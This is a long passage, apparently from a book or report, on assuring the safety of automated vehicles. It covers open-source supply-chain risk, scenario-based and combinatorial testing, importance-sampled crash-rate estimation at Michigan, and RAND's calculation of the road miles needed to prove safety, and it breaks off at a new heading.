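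The case for open code is that customers can check both. Freund didn't work on xz and needed nobody's permission to investigate it. If he had noticed the same delay in a closed product, he could have complained to the vendor, but tracing the cause and showing it to everyone else would have been far harder. Outsiders could also compare the release with the repository, and other engineers began analyzing the hidden code within days. The weaknesses that Cheng and colleagues measured in Apollo and Autoware are also public because the code is open.

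Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. The altered xz was public for almost five weeks before anyone understood what it did. A vendor of closed-source software may know who its programmers are, and can agree by contract to supply the documents that ISO 26262 calls for. Open code is easier to investigate once somebody suspects a problem, but it is easier to assure beforehand only if someone does the work. Companies that use the code often assume that the maintainers have done it.

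Many maintainers object to that assumption, with good reason. Open-source licences usually provide the software without any warranty, and a volunteer who writes a compression library can't know whether it will be used in a photo album or a braking computer. The carmaker does know, and it is the only one paid for the car. The pressure on Collin also shows the risk of users demanding more from a volunteer than he can give, since the person who offered to help him was the attacker.

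The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the objection. It places the main duties on manufacturers, exempts volunteers who don't develop software as a commercial activity, and gives lighter duties, without fines, to the foundations that support open-source projects. However, it doesn't require anyone to pay maintainers. It also doesn't cover cars, so its duty to send repairs back to the maintainer doesn't apply to carmakers. A carmaker can still keep and repair its own copy of a library privately, but this only works if someone keeps the copy up to date, as the old copies of RTKLIB in driving software show.

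Shared security work still has little funding. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and the two engineers who handled the LiteLLM attack with the project's developers are paid by an outside funder. Their report on the attack ends with a request for donations.

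## How many tests one traffic situation needs

A carmaker that knows all the code in its car still has to test how the car drives. In a common motorway situation, which engineers call a cut-in, another car overtakes the automated vehicle and moves into the lane just ahead of it. A simulator can't run a cut-in until someone has chosen every speed and distance, and each set of choices is a separate test.

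### From a sentence to an exact test

PEGASUS, a German research project with government funding, developed a method for turning situations like this into tests. It was an alternative to judging a car by the distance it has driven, which is impractical for highly automated cars, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The method describes each situation at three levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define as functional, logical and concrete scenarios:

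| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the automated vehicle and moves into the right lane ahead of it |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | As the car crosses the lane marking, it is 3 to 12 metres ahead and between 5 metres per second slower and 2 faster. It is halfway across 0.5 to 4 seconds later |
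| Concrete | One value for each parameter | The car is 8 metres ahead and 3 metres per second slower, and is halfway across after 2 seconds |

The ranges come from a worked example in Hungar's *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (2018), a PEGASUS presentation from the German Aerospace Center. A logical scenario can also specify how likely each value is and which values can occur together. For instance, an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes.

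Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track, and engineers must add a pass criterion to make it a test case (*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020). For the cut-in, the obvious criterion is that the cars don't touch.

Engineers also need a format that simulators can read. ASAM publishes two. OpenDRIVE describes the road, its lanes and its signals, and OpenSCENARIO describes what the road users do and in what order. OpenSCENARIO 2.0 lets engineers describe a scenario in more general terms, from which software generates tests partly at random, according to RoboticLab's *Testing Infrastructure*.

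A shared format makes it easier to run the same cut-in in several simulators, but the results may still differ. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), the older OpenSCENARIO format has no model of how drivers behave and no detailed model of how vehicles move, so each simulator supplies its own. The scenarios themselves can also contain mistakes. Hungar compares logical scenarios to computer programs and warns that nobody writes a reasonably complex one correctly the first time.

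### Nine years of simulation

A range such as 3 to 12 metres contains infinitely many distances, so engineers have to pick a few to test. They might vary ten factors in the cut-in: the automated vehicle's speed, the other car's relative speed, the gap between them, the duration of the lane change, how hard the other car then brakes, the distance to the next vehicle ahead, the type of vehicle cutting in, the road's curve, the road's grip and the light.

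With five values for each of the ten factors, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At 30 seconds each, one computer would need about nine years to simulate them all. Ul Haq and colleagues needed half an hour per scenario for their steering networks, and at that rate the simulations would take 557 years.

An eleventh factor, such as the amount of spray from the road, multiplies the number of tests by five, which raises the testing time from nine years to 46. A thousand computers could finish the ten-factor grid in three and a half days, but 15 factors produce about 30.5 billion combinations, which would take the same computers 29 years.

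These figures assume that one run of each test is enough. Huai and colleagues found a crash in Apollo that happened in only one run out of five. To catch such a crash reliably, testers would have to run every combination 14 times, which would take one computer about 130 years.

The ten factors also leave out most of what the other road users decide to do. Suppose there are three of them, and each chooses at five moments whether to keep going, brake, accelerate or change lanes. That makes 15 choices with four options each, or 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 sequences. Testing them all would take one computer about a thousand years, even with only one set of speeds and distances. Many make no sense, such as a stationary car that keeps braking, but removing nine out of ten would still leave more than 100 million.

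The automated vehicle can also respond in different ways. If it responds to a cut-in by braking, the distance to the car behind matters, but if it changes lanes, the traffic in the next lane matters instead. Hungar handles this by splitting the situation into logical scenarios, one for each sequence of actions. He expects the resulting list to be long but manageable by hand. But the list depends partly on the software, because a new version that changes lanes more readily could get into situations that the old version always avoided.

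### Testing every pair of values

Combinatorial testing is the standard way to reduce these numbers. Engineers choose a much smaller set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once, instead of running every combination of all ten factors.

Suppose there are only three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

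| Test | Gap | Other car | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Slower | Dry |
| 2 | Short | Faster | Wet |
| 3 | Long | Slower | Wet |
| 4 | Long | Faster | Dry |

The tests combine a short gap with both a slower and a faster car, and with both a dry and a wet road. They cover every other pair of values too. If a short gap and a slower car are enough to cause a crash, test 1 will reveal it. But no test combines a short gap, a slower car and a wet road, which is probably the most dangerous of the eight combinations.

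Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. In the ten-factor cut-in, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 combinations of values for each, so the tests have to cover 1,125 pairs. Each test covers 45 pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. By the same reasoning, covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests.

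For ten factors, however, 25 tests can't cover every pair of values. Each pair would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could have the same values for two factors. Each test would therefore share its value for the first factor with four others, its value for the second with four more, and so on. There are only 24 other tests, so this works for at most six factors.

Colbourn and colleagues (2010) published tables of the proven minimums and the smallest arrays that anyone had found. For ten factors with five values each, they give:

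| Every combination of | Simple minimum | Proven minimum | Best known in 2010 | Time at 30 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 25 | 29 | 36 | 18 minutes |
| 3 values | 125 | 145 | 185 | 1.5 hours |
| 4 values | 625 | 725 | 1,245 | 10 hours |
| 5 values | 3,125 | 3,625 | 8,169 | 3 days |
| 6 values | 15,625 | 16,875 | 44,368 | 15 days |

The times are based on the best known array sizes, though someone may have found smaller arrays since. Colbourn kept a longer set of tables online for many years. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) reports that they were discontinued in 2025 after he retired, and that the latest surviving copy dates from November 2024. The exact record hardly matters to a carmaker, since 40 tests would be almost as convenient as 36.

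Impossible combinations are a bigger problem. If the automated vehicle is standing still in a traffic jam, for example, no car can cut in at a lower speed. A test that includes this pair can't run, so the engineers also lose the other 44 pairs it would have covered. They need arrays that avoid such combinations, but building them is a separate task that Grömping doesn't address.

### Do a few factors cause most failures?

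Covering arrays are useful only if failures depend on a few factors at a time. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They studied failures in ordinary software, including a web browser, a web server and medical devices. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six.

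If this were also true of driving software, 44,368 tests could find every repeatable failure in the ten-factor grid, and running them would take 15 days instead of nine years.

The finding probably does apply to some of the code in a car. A fault in hand-written software often depends on a few conditions, and a test reveals it when all of them are true. For instance, it took little more than a late message for Autoware to erase the wrong traffic-light message.

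A learned perception network, by contrast, combines small contributions from many parts of an image, so many slightly unfavourable conditions can add up to a failure. Suppose a detector is normally 95% confident that it sees a car, and each of the ten factors has one bad value that lowers this confidence by 6 percentage points. If the software ignores anything below 50%, it still reports the car with seven bad values, when confidence is 53%, but not with eight, when it is 47%.

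An array that covers every combination of three values doesn't have to include a test with eight bad values. If its 185 tests mix the values more or less at random, the chance that at least one of them has eight bad values is about 1 in 70.

Real networks are less tidy than this, but experiments on complete driving systems give some reason for concern. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems from the group's earlier experiments. LMDrive had to merge into a road where another car was approaching. When that car was 35 metres from the merge point, LMDrive merged safely ahead of it. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the second car shouldn't have affected the decision, and few testers would have included it as a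 factor.

The same researchers report that a driving system can pass a test and then fail it when they rotate the whole scene on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged. These experiments tested whole driving systems, so they can't show how many factors it takes to make a detector fail. But they are a good reason not to assume that Kuhn's limit of six factors applies to learned software.

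### What a grid leaves out

Covering arrays also depend on which factors engineers choose. PEGASUS has a checklist of six layers: the road's shape, its signs and other fixed equipment, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. Comparing the ten factors in the cut-in with this checklist shows that they omit roadworks and errors in the stored map. A map error contributed to the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco.

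But a checklist can't include every detail within each layer. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could have varied a pedestrian's speed, direction and distance in thousands of tests without having the pedestrian push a bicycle.

Tests can also miss failures that occur only between the chosen values. Tests at gaps of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres, for example, can't reveal a failure that happens only between 9 and 11 metres. An earlier study of Apollo, Autoware and two other systems, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), found accidents and traffic violations that depended on finely tuned positions and speeds. It argues that random simulation would have trouble finding such cases.

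A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a failure occurs only when the gap is within one particular metre of a 30-metre range and the relative speed is within one particular band, 0.5 metres per second wide, of a range of 10 metres per second. Only 1 in 600 random tests would trigger it, and testers would need about 1,800 tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If a third factor also had to be within one particular twentieth of its range, they would need about 36,000.

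What happened just before a test can also affect the result. Li and colleagues found that for seven of eight open driving systems, braking safely from one speed didn't guarantee braking safely from every lower speed the car passed through on the way. When Apollo started a test at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it had slowed to that speed from 30.

The researchers found the same problem with acceleration in all eight systems. The simple driving system built into the CARLA simulator started at 5 metres per second, crossed a junction ahead of an approaching car and stopped safely behind a stationary one. When they started a new test partway through that run, with the same positions and speeds, the system accelerated more gently and hit the approaching car. A tester who counted that moment as already tested would have missed the crash.

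### Crashes that the car couldn't avoid

Because random tests miss so much, many researchers use software that searches for crashes. For the cut-in, it might keep shortening the gap or making the other car brake harder until the automated vehicle hits it. But it may find tests that no driving software could pass.

Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 22 metres per second, or about 80 km/h, when a car cuts in ahead of it at 17 metres per second. If the automated vehicle takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 5 × 0.5 + 5² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 4.3 metres, before the speeds match, so braking can't prevent contact if the gap is only 3 metres. If the other car also brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared, the automated vehicle needs a gap of about 25 metres to avoid hitting it.

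Li and colleagues argue that many published methods generate tests like these, which are impossible for the tested vehicle to pass, so failing them says nothing against its software. They call the result a false rejection. As evidence, they collected figures on who was to blame for simulated crashes:

| Source of the tests | Crashes | Crashes not attributable to the tested vehicle |
|---|---|---|
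| Other cars placed at random and driven at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search tool | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, a search tool | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |

These figures are a serious problem for anyone who simply counts crashes. But they don't show that all of those crashes were unavoidable, because a driver who cuts in too closely is at fault even if an alert driver behind could have braked in time.

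Li and colleagues also go too far when they exclude other drivers' rule-breaking from normal operation. They say that if another driver unexpectedly runs a stop sign and causes an accident, the accident shouldn't count as a failure of the automated vehicle. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but drivers do run stop signs, and passengers need the car to respond as well as it can.

An unavoidable crash can still be a useful test if the pass mark is different. Suppose the car that cuts in brakes to a stop and the gap is 20 metres instead of the 25 needed to avoid a crash. If the automated vehicle brakes as described, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 8 metres per second. If it doesn't brake at all, the difference is more than 17. A test that records only whether the cars collided would give the same result in both cases.

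Tests can also be too easy. Li and colleagues consider a car that merges into another road without checking for traffic. If it and an approaching car travel at the same speed, they collide only if their starting distances from the merge point differ by less than about 10 metres. If each starts at a random distance of up to 100 metres, the merging car passes 81% of the tests. A cut-in with a very long gap has the same weakness, because a car that doesn't react to it will still pass.

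Totals can mislead even when the individual tests are fair. A tool called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

Li and colleagues propose using a car's measured braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest version of a situation it could still handle, and concentrating the tests there. In the simplest cut-in above, that would mean gaps just over 4.3 metres. They worked out the method for merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions, with one approaching car and one stationary car ahead. All eight driving systems failed some tests near the limit, often because they tried to go when they should have waited.

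Five of the eight systems failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed, including Apollo, which did so in 3.9% of the lane-change tests. Passing the hardest test therefore doesn't show that a car can be trusted with all the easier ones. If it did, far fewer tests would be needed. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to design driving systems that behave consistently enough to test, though they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for end-to-end systems.

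### What coverage could mean

Developers want to report a single figure for how much of the possible driving they have tested, but unlike code coverage, such a figure could mean several things. For example, an array of 36 tests covers 100% of the pairs of values in the ten-factor cut-in, at most 29% of the combinations of three values, and less than 0.0004% of the combinations of all ten.

None of these figures reflects how often a situation occurs on real roads. Engineers could instead measure the share of everyday driving that their tests represent, but then a set of ordinary cut-ins in dry weather could score highly while leaving out the rare ones that kill people. To turn the results into a crash rate, they would also need to know how often each version of the situation occurs and how badly it injures people, and Hungar found only sparse data and rough models for this.

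Road layouts need their own measure of test coverage. The ten maps supplied with CARLA contain only two roundabouts, according to Li and colleagues, so a tester who picks routes at random could run thousands of tests and rarely reach one.

Li and colleagues (2024) suggest a sensible requirement for any coverage measure, which is that a system should get about the same score on two sets of tests with the same coverage. Pair coverage doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose one set uses gaps of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres, and another uses 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Both can cover every pair, but only the second can find a failure that occurs between 9 and 11 metres.

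Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that the usual ways of selecting concrete scenarios lacked a method for determining meaningful coverage. Researchers are still proposing new coverage measures, including the graph-based one published in 2026. Disagreement over which measure to use is hard to settle because a useful one depends on which differences between scenarios matter to the software, and for a learned system nobody knows all of them in advance.

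This is a practical problem for anyone who has to approve a car. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the last step of the PEGASUS method, which compares the test results with safety claims that engineers set beforehand. A claim that the car passed every test in the database is easy to check, but its value depends on what the database contains. RoboticLab adds that developers can tune AI systems too closely to a fixed set of tests, so a perfect score may partly reflect that tuning.

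### Scenarios that nobody listed

A measure based on a list leaves out anything missing from that list. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, is the standard that deals most directly with this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but can't recognise a person in an unusual position. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults.

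ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For a known hazardous scenario, such as a cut-in with a short gap, developers can improve the car or restrict where it drives, then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard is useful because it makes this search a separate task, which developers can't complete just by passing more tests of cut-ins that engineers have already described.

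Random generation can produce combinations that nobody thought of, but only from elements that someone put into the simulator. If the simulator has no trailers, random generation will never produce a car that cuts in while towing one.

Real driving doesn't have this limit. RoboticLab describes how Tesla uses its customers' cars as a large test fleet, treating a driver's correction as a sign that the software was wrong. The situations are always realistic, but new ones arrive slowly and only from places where people drive Teslas. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show that companies still find important gaps after their cars are in service.

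Road data can at least give a rough idea of how much is missing. One method, Good–Turing estimation, is based on the number of event types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a company records 10,000 cut-ins, sorts them into types and finds 20 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next cut-in will be of a new type is then about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. A fleet that encounters 1,000 cut-ins a day would encounter about two new types on the first day, on average.

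The estimate works only if future driving resembles the driving in the data, so it may fail when the company expands to a new city. It also depends on how finely engineers sort the cut-ins. If they ignore trailers, a cut-in by a car towing one won't count as new, even if the software has never encountered one.

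## The University of Michigan's accelerated tests: estimating crash rates from chosen scenarios

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed tests that stage dangerous situations often and still estimate how often an autonomous vehicle would crash in normal traffic. Waiting for dangers such as close cut-ins to happen naturally would give a true crash rate, but far too slowly. Staging hundreds of them is faster, but it produces far more crashes than the same car would have in ordinary traffic, so the share of tests that end in a crash overstates the car's real crash rate.

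The tests use a statistical method called importance sampling. Testers make dangerous situations more common, keep track of how much more common, and correct for it afterwards by giving each result a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in natural traffic ÷ its probability in the test

They add up the weights of the tests that ended in a crash and divide by the total number of tests. In symbols:

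crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Aᵢ × P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, xᵢ is what the other traffic did in test i, and P and q are the probabilities of that behavior in natural traffic and in the test. Aᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a car meets a certain danger once in 100,000 trips and crashes in 2% of those encounters. Its true crash rate is 2 in 10 million trips. Testers run 10,000 simulated trips and make the danger occur in half of them, so the car meets it 5,000 times and crashes 100 times. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2), or 0.00002, so the weights add up to 0.002. Dividing by 10,000 tests gives 2 in 10 million, the true rate. In natural traffic, the testers would have needed about 500 million trips to see 100 of these crashes.

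### Changing one vehicle at a time

A real drive involves many manoeuvres by many vehicles, and a test's weight is the product of the weights of all the manoeuvres whose probabilities testers changed. If a crash follows three manoeuvres that were each made 100 times likelier than normal, its weight is one in a million. If testers changed the probabilities for every vehicle at every moment, the weights would vary so widely that a few tests could determine the whole estimate.

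Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by changing the behaviour of at most one vehicle at any moment. They chose this limit because most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time.

The researchers simulated motorway traffic using recordings of real drivers. Every simulated second, the software took each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make, multiplied how often a human driver would make it by how likely it was to cause a crash, and added up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total became more likely to do something dangerous, and all the others drove naturally. The researchers altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car being tested.

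The Michigan researchers tried this on two simple simulated cars, in tests 400 metres long. To estimate the first car's crash rate to within about 30%, they needed 43.9 million tests in natural traffic but only 87,400 in the altered traffic, about 500 times fewer. For the second, safer car, they needed 141 million tests in natural traffic and 23,200 in the altered traffic, about 6,000 times fewer. The second car crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests, but after weighting, this came to one crash every 1.54 million miles.

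The testers treated the car's own software as a black box, so the testing software also had to predict which manoeuvres would endanger the car, using a simple model of a car as a stand-in. Poor predictions make the tests slower, but they don't bias the estimated crash rate as long as every manoeuvre that could cause a crash keeps some chance of happening. Feng and colleagues ensured this by drawing a fixed share of the altered vehicle's choices from natural driving.

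### The curse of rarity

In more complex traffic, the researchers wanted a neural network to learn when a background vehicle should do something dangerous. But a network trained on ordinary traffic learns very little about danger. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the other 999,999 add mostly noise to the training. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of each training step is then at least a million times larger than it would be with only the dangerous moments.

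The curse also affects testing, and it gets worse as cars improve. In a million miles of testing, a car that crashes every 100,000 miles gives engineers about ten crashes to study, while a car 100 times safer will probably give them none.

The Michigan group's best-known answer is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Feng, Sun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They removed the uneventful moments from a neural network's training data so that it learned only from moments that mattered for safety. The network then controlled the background traffic around a real car running Autoware.

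The car drove on two closed tracks in Michigan: the urban streets of the university's Mcity site and a highway track in Ypsilanti. All the other vehicles were virtual, so they could run red lights in front of the car without putting anyone at risk.

According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the test miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. Feng and colleagues give a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Both figures are relative to waiting for danger to arise in natural traffic, which is about the slowest way to test, so they don't show how much faster the method is than other ways of choosing scenarios.

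### A crash every 332 miles

The group has since turned the method into a proposed safety exam that outsiders could give to any company's car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide it into two tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. One resembles a human driving test and covers 14 set situations. In the other, the car drives laps through a simulated Mcity with traffic lights, three roundabouts and background traffic that sometimes turns dangerous.

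The results are in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The researchers examined Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, which passed only six of the 14 situations. These are some of the results, with each test case run three times:

| Situation | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
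| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |

The researchers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true position of every road user, but it still hit most of the jaywalkers.

In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware's weighted crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so Autoware's rate was roughly 1,000 times higher. The human figure comes from crash records, which probably omit many minor collisions, while the simulator also counted collisions at under 5 mph. That could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

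The laps also exposed faults nobody had set out to test for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck trying to steer round a merging car, but only when the two cars were in a particular position. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

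This is good evidence that the method finds faults, but little evidence of how fast it is. In ordinary simulation, a car this bad would crash 100 times in about 33,000 miles, while a car as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million miles. The 2021 experiment is a better guide to the speed-up because its simulated cars went more than 500,000 miles between crashes.

### How the estimate can go wrong

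An error in the assumed natural probabilities carries over into the estimated crash rate, and running more tests won't correct it. If the danger in the earlier example occurs once in 20,000 trips instead of the assumed once in 100,000, the estimate will be five times too low.

Liu and colleagues' simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Their simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and the method adjusts how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real ones. The two rates are therefore close partly by design, which makes the match weaker evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic. The match also doesn't show that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to a driverless car.

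Other traffic models can make dangerous behaviour too rare. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes a standard predictor that keeps only the six most likely ways traffic could develop, so it under-represents the rare ones that lead to crashes.

Weighting can't correct for anything the model leaves out. The 2021 simulation had only vehicles on dry motorways in daylight, so its crash rates don't cover pedestrians, rain or darkness.

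The estimate can also be badly wrong by chance. Suppose the car in the earlier example has a second fault, which makes it crash on one in a million ordinary trips. Its true crash rate is then 12 in 10 million. Only 5,000 of the tests are ordinary trips, so there is a 99.5% chance that the second fault causes no crash in any of them. The testers would report about 2 in 10 million, a sixth of the true rate. If the fault did cause one crash, that crash would have a weight of about 2, compared with 0.00002 for each of the others. The testers would then report about 2 in 10,000, more than 150 times the true rate.

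The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many test programmes, but a company normally runs only one. Checking whether a single result dominates the total would reveal the second error but not the first, which is much more likely.

### Worlds generated by AI

The Michigan tests mostly leave out cameras and lidar. Learned world simulators, AI models that generate a driving scene and what the car's sensors would record in it, could help fill this gap. Waymo announced one in February 2026, and the tornado and elephant mentioned earlier come from it. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera and lidar data.

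The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo as saying the model lets it explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet". In November 2026, Nvidia and the South Korean university KAIST presented BirdDreams, a world model in which surrounding traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres (Dobler, 2026, *BirdDreams*).

Such simulators are well suited to finding failures, but estimating a crash rate with them is harder because it requires knowing how likely each scenario is in real driving. Nobody knows how often a robotaxi will meet an elephant, for example, and a fleet that has never met one has no data from which to estimate it. The generated sensor data may also be easier or harder to interpret than real data, and different simulators already give different results for much simpler scenes.

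### When a tester may stop

A set of tests can be good at finding faults but poor at estimating the remaining risk, or the reverse. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that testers should stop when the remaining risk is acceptably low, rather than when they have covered a certain share of a list of scenarios.

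They measure this risk as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its normal driving. To calculate it, testers multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by how common that type is, then add up the results. Suppose they have shown that a car fails in fewer than one in a million scenarios of the types that make up 99.9% of its driving. If it fails in 1% of the remaining scenarios, those failures add 1 in 100,000 to the total, more than ten times as much as the other 99.9% adds.

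Choosing scenarios isn't always the best way to reduce the risk, either. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests, divided equally among 100 types of scenario, and compare this with 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from normal driving:

| Fault | Chance of finding it with equal numbers of each type | Chance of finding it with random driving |
|---|---|---|
| Affects 1 in 50 roundabout entries, which are 0.1% of scenarios | 87% | 18% |
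| Affects 1 in 1,000 cases of following a car, which are 30% of scenarios | 10% | 95% |

The second fault would cause 15 times as many failures on the road, yet tests using the chosen scenarios would probably miss it. Zhao and colleagues mention an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many faults like those and barely improve safety.

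Liu and colleagues do have a stopping rule for their 14 set situations. They add test cases until they reach a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that a car that passes every case can handle the situation. The cut-in took 36 cases. The rule assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and it defines "similar" more narrowly for harder cases.

The small number depends on that assumption, which is doubtful because Li and colleagues found driving systems that failed tests easier than ones they had passed. Three runs of each case may also be too few, because one of Apollo's crashes happened in only one run out of five. The 95% is therefore only as reliable as the assumption, and it doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe in cut-ins.

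Testers also need to know how far to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing its failure rate with the rate on real roads. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The confidence is only 83%, so the engineers improve the simulator until it passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

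That narrow range is for the rate in the simulator. The rate on the road could still differ by a couple of percentage points, which is a lot when the rate is about 3%. The engineers also improved the simulator until it agreed with one small set of real scenarios, so it may agree less well with another set.

The comparison barely works for crashes. Even if each of the 500 real scenarios lasted a mile, a car as safe as Michigan's human drivers would have a 99.85% chance of getting through them without a crash. If it did, a simulator in which the car could never crash would appear to match the road perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want separate evidence that the simulator's physics is sound, and they would repeat the comparison as the car drives more real miles.

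## RAND's calculation of how many miles would prove safety

An obvious way to prove that a car is safe, without having to ask whether a simulator is realistic, is to drive it a long way on real roads and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, calculated how many miles this would take in *Driving to safety*. Their human benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

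### 275 million miles without a death

If a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of a mile without a death is R = 1 − F = 0.9999999891. The chance of two such miles in a row is R × R, and the chance of n in a row is Rⁿ.

This car would have a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would be very weak evidence of safety. The chance falls to 34% over 100 million miles and to 5% over 275 million. If a car gets through 275 million miles without a death, either it is safer than a human driver or it has had the kind of luck that a car no safer than a human would have at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. In symbols, with C for the confidence level:

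C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F, the required distance is close to 3 ÷ F, or three times the distance that human drivers cover per death. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it.

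The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That level would require 64 million miles, while 99% would require 422 million.

Testers can't calculate the chance that the car is safer than a human driver from the confidence level alone. They would also need an estimate of that chance from before the test, which the formula leaves out.

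A car safer than a human driver can still fail this test. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

### After a death

If somebody dies during the test, the car can still pass, but it has to drive further. Suppose human drivers would have m deaths, on average, over some distance. The chance that a car exactly as dangerous has none is e⁻ᵐ, and the chance that it has exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. The two add up to 5% when m is 4.74, which corresponds to 435 million miles. The same method works for two deaths:

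| Deaths during the test | Deaths expected from human drivers over the same distance | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

The blog post *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) applies this reasoning to Tesla's report of one death in 130 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, compared with one in 94 million on US roads. A single death in 130 million miles gives 95% confidence only that Autopilot averages at least 27.4 million miles per death, so it could have been safer than ordinary driving or more than three times as dangerous.

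The distances in the table apply only if testers choose one of them in advance. Suppose a company plans to stop at 275 million miles, but extends the test to 435 million after one death and to 578 million after a second. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver then gets three chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

### Estimating the rate and proving an improvement

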